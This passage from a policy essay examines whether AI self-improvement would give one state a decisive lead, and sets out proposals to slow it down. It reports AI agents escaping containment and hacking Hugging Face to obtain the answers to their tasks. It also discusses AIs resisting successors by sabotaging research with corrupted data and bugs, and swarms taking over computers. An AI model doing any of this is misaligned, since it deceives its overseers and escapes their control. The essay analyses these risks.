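Recursive self-improvement would run on companies' internal models, and the gap between those models may be larger than the gap between released ones. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, the policy writer Dean Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". A company can use a model to develop the next one without releasing it first. Suppose an American company uses its best model internally for six months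 before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good model four months after that, as soon as it is ready. The releases are four months apart, but the real gap is ten months. If the Chinese company had also held its model back for six months, the real gap would be four months.

### Whether a follower could keep up

A state that is behind can copy methods, which spread through publications and researchers who change jobs, or steal the finished model. A model is a file of weights, which Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal if it wanted to. Delaney adds that if such theft remained possible deep into an intelligence explosion, a large lead might never open up.

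Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could leave rivals far behind, but they also describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax" and cite this as evidence that states could sabotage a project. Lax security would also make models easier to steal. A stolen model that can do AI research is especially valuable because the thief can use it to start its own recursion. The commenter beneath Wildeford and Delaney's critique suggests counting theft as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. On that view, theft is one way deterrence would work rather than an objection to the theory.

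Theft has limits, though, because a stolen model is out of date as soon as the leader trains a better one, and fast self-improvement would soon produce one. The thief would have to keep breaking in, while the leader could use its own AI to improve its defences. Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge that large advances in AI-enabled cyberattack or defence could change the situation.

A country that steals a model also needs chips to run it. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might prevent it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. Such a shortage matters more during recursive self-improvement than in ordinary development, because a country's chips limit how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do. The argument that theft would prevent a decisive lead is therefore strongest if the recursion is slow or the two countries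 have similar amounts of computing power.

### Why the process might lose force

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help to improve their successors. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter *Interconnects*, Lambert expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential. An intelligence explosion would need each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to stay efficient as it grew. Lambert thinks friction will prevent this.

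Some of the friction arises because AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on unseen text. But a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful, and the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of neural networks, caused excitement when he was a doctoral student but never changed his job.

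Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who can hand work to three or four agents gains a lot, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Copies of one model tend to come up with similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth copy adds much less than the first.

Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 20% of the time in AI development goes on experiments and decisions that nobody can hurry, even unlimited agents can make the process at most five times faster. By the same rule, the AIs in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, which work at 100 times human pace, would have to take over tasks that now fill about 91% of the time to speed up development tenfold.

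The last source of friction Lambert describes is politics inside companies, where people will still decide which projects get the chips. He regards this as a minor obstacle, and it would be smaller still in a national emergency, because a government that feared losing to a rival could order a company to give its AIs all the chips they needed.

Ball is less confident than Lambert about how much will change. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of them looking for improvements to the current kind of model and 200 looking for new paradigms. AI can already do much of the routine work, because much of it is writing software. When Ball wrote, models often failed completely to come up with interesting hypotheses.

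Routine work can still produce large gains. Amodei has said that better methods let individual laboratories get about four times as much from the same computing power each year. Ball considers what might happen if automated researchers greatly enlarged the workforce. The table also shows how far a rival would fall behind in one year if it started level and continued at the old rate.

| Effect of automation on the yearly gain | New yearly gain | Leader's advantage after a year |
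|---|---|---|
| 20% larger | 4.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Twice as large | 8 times | 2 times |
| Ten times as large | 40 times | 10 times |

Ball thinks the bottom row is unlikely, because human researchers may already be finding most of the practical improvements. In his most pessimistic scenario, there are no improvements beyond those humans would find, and AI only finds them sooner. The leader would then run out of improvements first, and the follower would eventually catch up.

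New paradigms are harder to predict. Even if models produced no original ideas, a talented researcher could use many automated assistants to test an idea far more thoroughly than before. Ball thinks it would be strange if this brought no meaningful gains. A new paradigm may also be more dangerous to a rival than a more efficient version of a familiar model, because the rival can look for the same efficiencies itself but may not know that the new paradigm exists.

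### An AI that might not want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, offers a different reason why self-improvement might stall. He argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave.

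In his example, an AI trained with rewards for making paper clips learns to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. It then trains a better AI with the same reward. The new AI discovers that casting clips in a mould is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The first AI now has a more capable competitor for the world's metal. It couldn't have copied its goal into the new AI, because it can't read its own weights.

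Whether an AI would hold back from improving AI depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI could be dangerous to it, and aligning the improved AI with its own goals. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and that alignment is the hardest. An AI would therefore understand the danger before it could align an improved AI. He predicts that if AIs had their way, progress would pause at roughly human level until they had solved alignment.

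This argument gives reason to think an AI is less likely to improve itself on its own initiative, but it does much less to rule out a recursion that a company or government starts. Salib says that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, including by running millions of human-level AIs and letting them coordinate freely. That is very close to an intelligence recursion. People could also use narrow AI systems that are unaware of their own goals and so have nothing to fear.

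An AI might resist orders to build a successor. Salib suggests that AIs could sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. Such sabotage might stop one state from gaining a decisive lead, but a state whose AI secretly wrecked its research would already have lost some control of that AI.

### Turning better models into power

Even a state with much better AI would need time to use it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by technologik, distinguishes the improvement of models from their wider effects on society, which depend on deployment and adoption. Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue that nobody knows how quickly superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, especially against a rival whose AI was not far behind.

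The economist Charles Jones attributes such delays to "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can do calculations almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model of the economy. Total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of many tasks:

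Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The number σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. For example, if σ is one half and two tasks produce Y₁ and Y₂, total output is Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task produces 1 unit, total output is 0.5. If AI makes the first task infinitely productive, total output rises only to 1, because the second task still produces only 1 unit.

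Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would add only a modest amount to total output, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* (2026). The same article reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%.

Jones and Tonetti apply weak links to research as well as to ordinary production. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth in their simulation reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These preliminary results depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in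 Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it assumes that automation will come sooner.

Weak links would slow a military build-up as well as economic growth. A superintelligence might design a better missile defence in a day, but the state would still have to obtain materials, build factories, test the interceptors and train crews. Rivals could use that time to copy the design or find a way around it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the leader could also field new weapons faster. This is more convincing for weapons made mostly of software, such as the "comprehensively destructive cyberweapons" they list, than for weapons that need a new industry.

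Jones also warns that weak links can make AI more dangerous. Production depends on every link in the chain, so an attacker has to break only one to stop it. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could do great harm by hacking a financial system, even if it hardly increased economic growth. AI's military effects could therefore still be fast even if its economic effects are slow.

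### Nuclear retaliation

Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to remove a rival's ability to retaliate before the rival noticed and intervened. A state can protect its nuclear command systems from most cyberattacks by isolating them from outside networks. Delaney also considers a more speculative attack, in which swarms of miniature drones set off small explosions to block missile launchers, but this would probably miss some launchers. If a country had 600 warheads and an attack disabled 95% of them, 30 would remain, enough to destroy many cities.

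Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the leader's faster rate of invention, but the rival could also keep adapting, by hiding its weapons better or building more of them. Only a small part of its arsenal would need to survive. The leader would need to be nearly certain that its attack would work, and it could never rehearse the whole attack.

Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would let the United States achieve its aims against any adversary, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, the US government might still decide that crushing China wasn't worth the risk to American cities or the loss of trade.

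Nuclear weapons protect a country better against conquest than against decline. A threat to destroy American cities is believable if the alternative is the end of the Chinese state, but much less believable if China is losing its export markets and its influence in Asia. Delaney counts China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party falls from power or if the country ceases to be a great power. Surviving warheads might keep the Party in power without keeping China a great power.

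## The case for slowing it by agreement and the case for racing to it

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to hold back recursive self-improvement by threatening to sabotage it. Many people who build frontier AI would rather have companies and governments agree to slow down. President Trump wants the United States to stay ahead of China and has refused to slow down. Much of the dispute comes from the worry that a company or country that slows down alone will lose the lead to someone less careful.

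### An option to slow down

Jack Clark and Marina Favaro set out Anthropic's position in the June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. They use the term RSI only for systems that autonomously build their own successors, and they describe three possible futures. Progress might stall, perhaps because more data and chips can't produce a great researcher's judgement, but they think this unlikely. AI might do most of the work while people still choose the directions and judge the results, which is where they think Anthropic is heading, given how much more code its engineers now produce. Or AI systems might start building their successors, at a pace set by the supply of computing power.

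Clark and Favaro are least sure what would happen to alignment in that last future. The rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, until people no longer understood the models and lost control of them. But well-aligned models might solve problems that human researchers couldn't, or be wise enough to stop.

Clark and Favaro therefore want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier did the same and could prove it, but it has not promised to stop alone. A company could pause on its own tomorrow, but Clark and Favaro think this would mainly change which company was in front.

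A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would need to check that the others had stopped, and Clark and Favaro note that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Anyone who carried on in secret could take the lead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, shows that rivals can build a system for checking on each other, but Clark and Favaro say such systems took decades to develop.

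A month later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools (Fortune, 2026). They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including chief executives and chief scientists.

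The letter would not restrict anything by itself. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the signatories asked for neither a stop nor a pause. But they did single out "automated AI development", which is close to RSI, for pacing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. This explains how people can sign such a letter and continue working on faster models. It also explains why they addressed it to a government, which can punish defectors.

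In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, say the letter's argument rests on three unstated claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and the option to slow down is a good way to handle the risk. They are unsure about these claims and warn that slower progress could delay cures for diseases. They recommend policies that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

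Congress has at least one proposal of that kind, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan wrote in response to the letter. According to Whitesides's office, the bill would have the government track AI self-improvement. It names the process directly, but a company could comply with a duty to monitor and still pursue recursive self-improvement at full speed.

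### A waiting period between generations

Dario Amodei has gone further than his company's June essay. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives RSI as his first reason for slowing down. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. He thinks RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

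His second reason is an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet. RSI increases this risk because it could improve the agents' abilities faster than anyone can fix their faults.

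Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. Today's models show those faults. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment.

He proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

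*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a US law that would bind only the frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block any launch, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The rules on internal use matter most for RSI, which would run on unreleased models.

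The outline also contains a speed limit on full RSI, as opposed to AI-assisted research. Amodei calls full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.

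Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs neutrons so that the chain reaction can't run away. The table uses invented figures to show how strong the wait's effect could be. It assumes that a new generation takes half a year of work at the ordinary pace and about 18 days when recursion makes the work ten times faster, and that work on the next generation stops during the wait.

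| Waiting period | Generations a year, ordinary pace | Generations a year, tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 20 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 11 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 3.4 |

A 90-day wait slows ordinary development by about a third, but it slows recursive self-improvement, the case that worries people most, by more than four fifths. Even if the research took no time, a company could produce only about four generations a year under this rule.

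In practice the effect would be smaller. People and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait, so the rule would weaken the feedback without stopping progress. A company might also advance in many small steps, none of which made its model "much more capable" than the one before. Regulators would have to define that phrase carefully, or count the total gain since the last wait.

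Anthropic already applies a milder rule to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it doesn't let that model do research on future models, except for safety work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

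Anthropic's competitors have not obviously slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the six weeks before Amodei announced the delay, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of RSI. Clark and Favaro predicted that competitors would keep going if one company slowed down alone, and this is the main reason Amodei wants a law.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that such a law would depend entirely on the regulator. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had made a similar charge, calling the November plan "regulatory capture". The plan's exemption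 for smaller companies partly addresses this, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would lose the exemption just when it began to threaten the leaders.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of it but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to evade them. The blogger adds that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. This is a serious problem for the waiting period, because without someone inside the company, a regulator would struggle to know which model was doing the research on day 30.

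### A ban on superintelligence

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. thezvi points out that only the first reason would disappear if every country paused together, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause in that case.

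On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor in the House. According to MeriTalk, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set safety rules. ControlAI, a campaign group, also wants a ban on superintelligence.

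The penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, people who tried to get round the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek a worldwide ban.

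The permanent ban targets a level of capability, whereas Amodei's waiting period targets the process that might lead there. The difference could matter if recursion is fast. If a company may automate its research as long as the result stays below superintelligence, it has to predict how capable each generation will be before training it, and a mistake could take it past the limit in one step. The temporary pause would guard against this while it lasted, because it would stop all frontier work.

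A ban in one country would not bind that country's rivals. Its supporters therefore need an international agreement even more than Amodei does, because they want American companies to give up the technology for good, whereas he is asking them to give up only months. The bill is far from becoming law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract, but described it as a sign that Sanders believes the public wants more aggressive action.

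### The reasoning for racing

People who want to race assume that someone will build the most powerful AI whatever the United States does. They argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will take the lead and gain whatever military and economic power the technology brings. They conclude that the United States should get there first. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used this reasoning when it proposed a new Manhattan Project to build AGI. RSI would be one way to reach that goal.

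Trump replied to Amodei's September essay that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. After his summit with Xi Jinping that month, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also ruled out closer cooperation on the technology, arguing that a leading country shouldn't open up its work to others. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

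Trump believes the United States leads by at least a year, and perhaps two. Amodei and Epoch AI both estimate a smaller lead. If Trump is right, the United States would lose less by slowing down than he suggests, because a country two years ahead can spend three months on safety and still be far in front. thezvi, who also thinks the lead is large, makes this argument. The argument for racing is strongest when the two countries are nearly level, which is also when Roussel and colleagues found that states are most likely to race.

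Advocates of racing could reply that a lead is easier to lose than to regain. Nobody knows in advance which month will matter, and a rival that catches up just as a recursion begins may pull ahead for good. If recursion is fast, this worry is reasonable, but the risk of losing control is also at its highest, and winning the race would not help a country whose own AI had escaped. The case for racing therefore also assumes that the winner would stay in control. Trump justifies that assumption by dismissing the danger. Someone who took the danger seriously would have to show why a country that rushed would manage the process better than one that took its time.

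A race to recursive self-improvement also has no clear finish line. The Manhattan Project was over, in a sense, once the bomb worked. But a government that was first to build one generation of AI could still feel it had to hurry on to the next.

The administration has acted less consistently than its slogans suggest. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. But these measures mainly affect who can use a finished model. They would do little to slow a company that kept its best model in-house and used it to develop the next one.

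### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei shares part of the argument for racing. He wants democracies to slow down but keep their lead, which he would do by slowing China more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports. They include limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. In November he added limits on China's remote access to data centres.

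These measures are essential to his plan, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the United States starts a tenfold recursion but waits 90 days after each generation, so it progresses at about 1.7 times the ordinary pace, as in the table. China reaches the same starting point seven months later and does not wait. By then the United States is ahead by about twelve months of ordinary progress. China, moving at the full tenfold pace, catches up in about six weeks.

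Recursive self-improvement in China would run at ten times the ordinary pace only if China had enough chips. If the chip controls held it to twice the ordinary pace, China would need more than three years to close the same gap. So one country could keep a speed limit while a rival ignores it, but only if the rival is short of computing power. If the controls fail, the United States has to either drop the speed limit or get China to accept one.

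China might be harder to persuade to accept a limit on recursive self-improvement while the United States is denying it chips. The two policies can coexist, since the United States signed the 1987 missile treaty while still restricting technology exports to the Soviet Union. But that treaty limited weapons that both sides already had, whereas a limit on recursive self-improvement agreed while the United States is ahead would leave China behind, possibly for as long as the limit lasted.

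### How China has answered

Beijing called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reports. *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei's text gives this complaint some basis, because he wants China to join in pacing AI but also wants to deny it the means to catch up.

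The complaint is about Amodei's motives and terms, not whether a self-improving AI could be dangerous. Official Chinese texts express at least part of that worry. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 refers to a "self-accelerating trend". *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further in a November 2026 essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

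A joint pause would require both sides to fear losing control, and the *Qiushi* essay is some evidence that the Chinese side does. This weakens one assumption behind the case for racing, that Chinese leaders would press on regardless of the danger. But an essay in a party journal doesn't commit the government to a policy, and China has reasons to talk about safety while trying to catch up. The essay also isn't evidence that Beijing would trust Washington to keep its word.

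A deal would probably have to offer China something, such as more chips or, as Hendrycks suggests, a share of the benefits. In his essays, Amodei puts more weight on what democracies should withhold.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the September summit they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the White House now calls "Super Intelligence", and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

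If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and began to attack Chinese networks, Washington could use such a channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. Beijing might still doubt the warning, but it would have an explanation other than war. The channel would do less to reduce fear before any incident, since a state has no duty to report recursive self-improvement that is going well.

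The two leaders talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

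Bessent's version covers only military decisions, so it would not apply to a laboratory that let its AI design the next model, even if the result changed the military balance. Xi's wording is broad enough to cover RSI, since a process with no humans in it is hard to describe as under human control, but it is a statement of principle with no means of enforcement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without trying to define it.

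Washington tightened export restrictions on advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and the leaders left that dispute unresolved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thinks progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI and chips, and that farm trade could help build trust. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

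### What the companies have promised the White House

At home, Trump prefers voluntary promises by companies to regulation. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. It is one page long and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves.

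The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and will make sure the models don't hack into systems unexpectedly. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it independently, and a committee of the company's board will oversee everyone involved.

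None of the four layers mentions recursive self-improvement or limits how much research an AI may do. A company could satisfy them all while its models designed their own successors, provided it watched them closely. But unsupervised recursion would be hard to reconcile with the promise to monitor models during training, so an auditor who took that promise seriously would have to ask what the company's internal models were working on.

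On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. For now, a company that misses a deadline therefore risks only embarrassment.

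## Whether automated AI research speeds up or levels off

Proposals to slow, deter or win a race to recursive self-improvement all assume that the process could be fast. Its speed depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the automated workforce, which then finds improvements sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each gain takes more work than the last. Most of the quantitative debate about an intelligence explosion is about which effect is stronger.

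### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published a model of this contest in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, which here means how much useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. E is total research effort, human and automated. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

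The debate centres on r, which is λ divided by β. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on those chips, so E grows in step with A. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

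| Months needed for | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second doubling | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| Third doubling | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth doubling | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 6 | 96 |
| All five (a 32-fold gain) | 17 | 30 | 186 |

All three cases begin at the same pace, but a 32-fold gain takes less than a year and a half at r = 2 and more than 15 years at r = 0.5. Even in the slow case, AI keeps improving without new chips or human help, which would still be recursive self-improvement but not an intelligence explosion.

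### Why the acceleration has to end

At r = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20 months. Taken literally, the model implies that AI would be infinitely efficient by then. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a similar calculation in 1985 that reached infinity after four years.

Nobody expects the acceleration to continue forever. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, and an acceleration that stopped after a thousandfold gain would still transform the balance of power.

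*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) identifies another problem with the infinite result. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. A real AI has to finish one round of improvement, for instance by training a new model, before the next can begin. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If a round can never take less than a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

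Growth can still be very fast with a minimum generation time, because each round can bring a larger gain than the last. If efficiency doubled in one round, quadrupled in the next and rose 16-fold in the one after, it would reach 128 times its starting level after three rounds of equal length. Ord concludes that such a process would by default grow faster than exponentially, but never become infinite.

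In practice the minimum may be long. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more, which is longer than the fourth doubling in the r = 2 column. AIs might avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training itself more efficient, but nobody knows how much either method would help.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software has become more efficient with how fast its research effort has grown. In AI, better software has cut the computing power needed for a given task by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the research staff of the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled slightly more often than research effort. From these figures, the economist Karthik Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence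 Explosion* (2026).

The earlier estimates mostly use training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. One is in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Davidson and Tom Houlden later studied computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues had already studied chess programs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, has the widest-ranging data. The table gives rounded figures from Tadepalli's compilation.

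| Estimate | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times compared with research inputs | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing power needed to run language models | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |

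Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The evidence therefore leans towards acceleration but does not rule out a slowdown.

The data behind these numbers are also poor, as Ho and Whitfill themselves argue. They measured research effort in each field by counting the people who had published papers on it, which misses researchers in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew enormously. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a developer has a lot of computing power and small ones otherwise. Crediting such an advance entirely to researchers makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which makes r look too low.

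Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across three fields to calculate how fast a full recursion would accelerate. They started from a doubling time of 4.5 months and found that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. This supports the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues supposed, though only after that period of acceleration.

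A weak point in the calculation is its averaged value for λ of 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ can't exceed 1, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds, but the extra six months would matter to a government deciding whether to intervene.

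The model may also fail when the workforce becomes very large. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the standard equations allow research to be divided among any number of people, with a gain from each doubling of the workforce. Many steps in research depend on the result of the previous one, so the millionth researcher may have nothing useful to do until somebody else finishes. The article still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, but probably a later one.

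### When chips are scarcer than researchers

Automation would greatly increase the supply of research labour. Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens (the word fragments language models process) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the number an AI uses to do a researcher's daily work. They estimate that those chips could support the equivalent of two million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AIs took as much computing power to run as today's AIs. But OpenAI couldn't give each of them enough chips to test their ideas, because experiments need computing power too.

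Economists use a formula to show how a shortage of one input limits the value of another:

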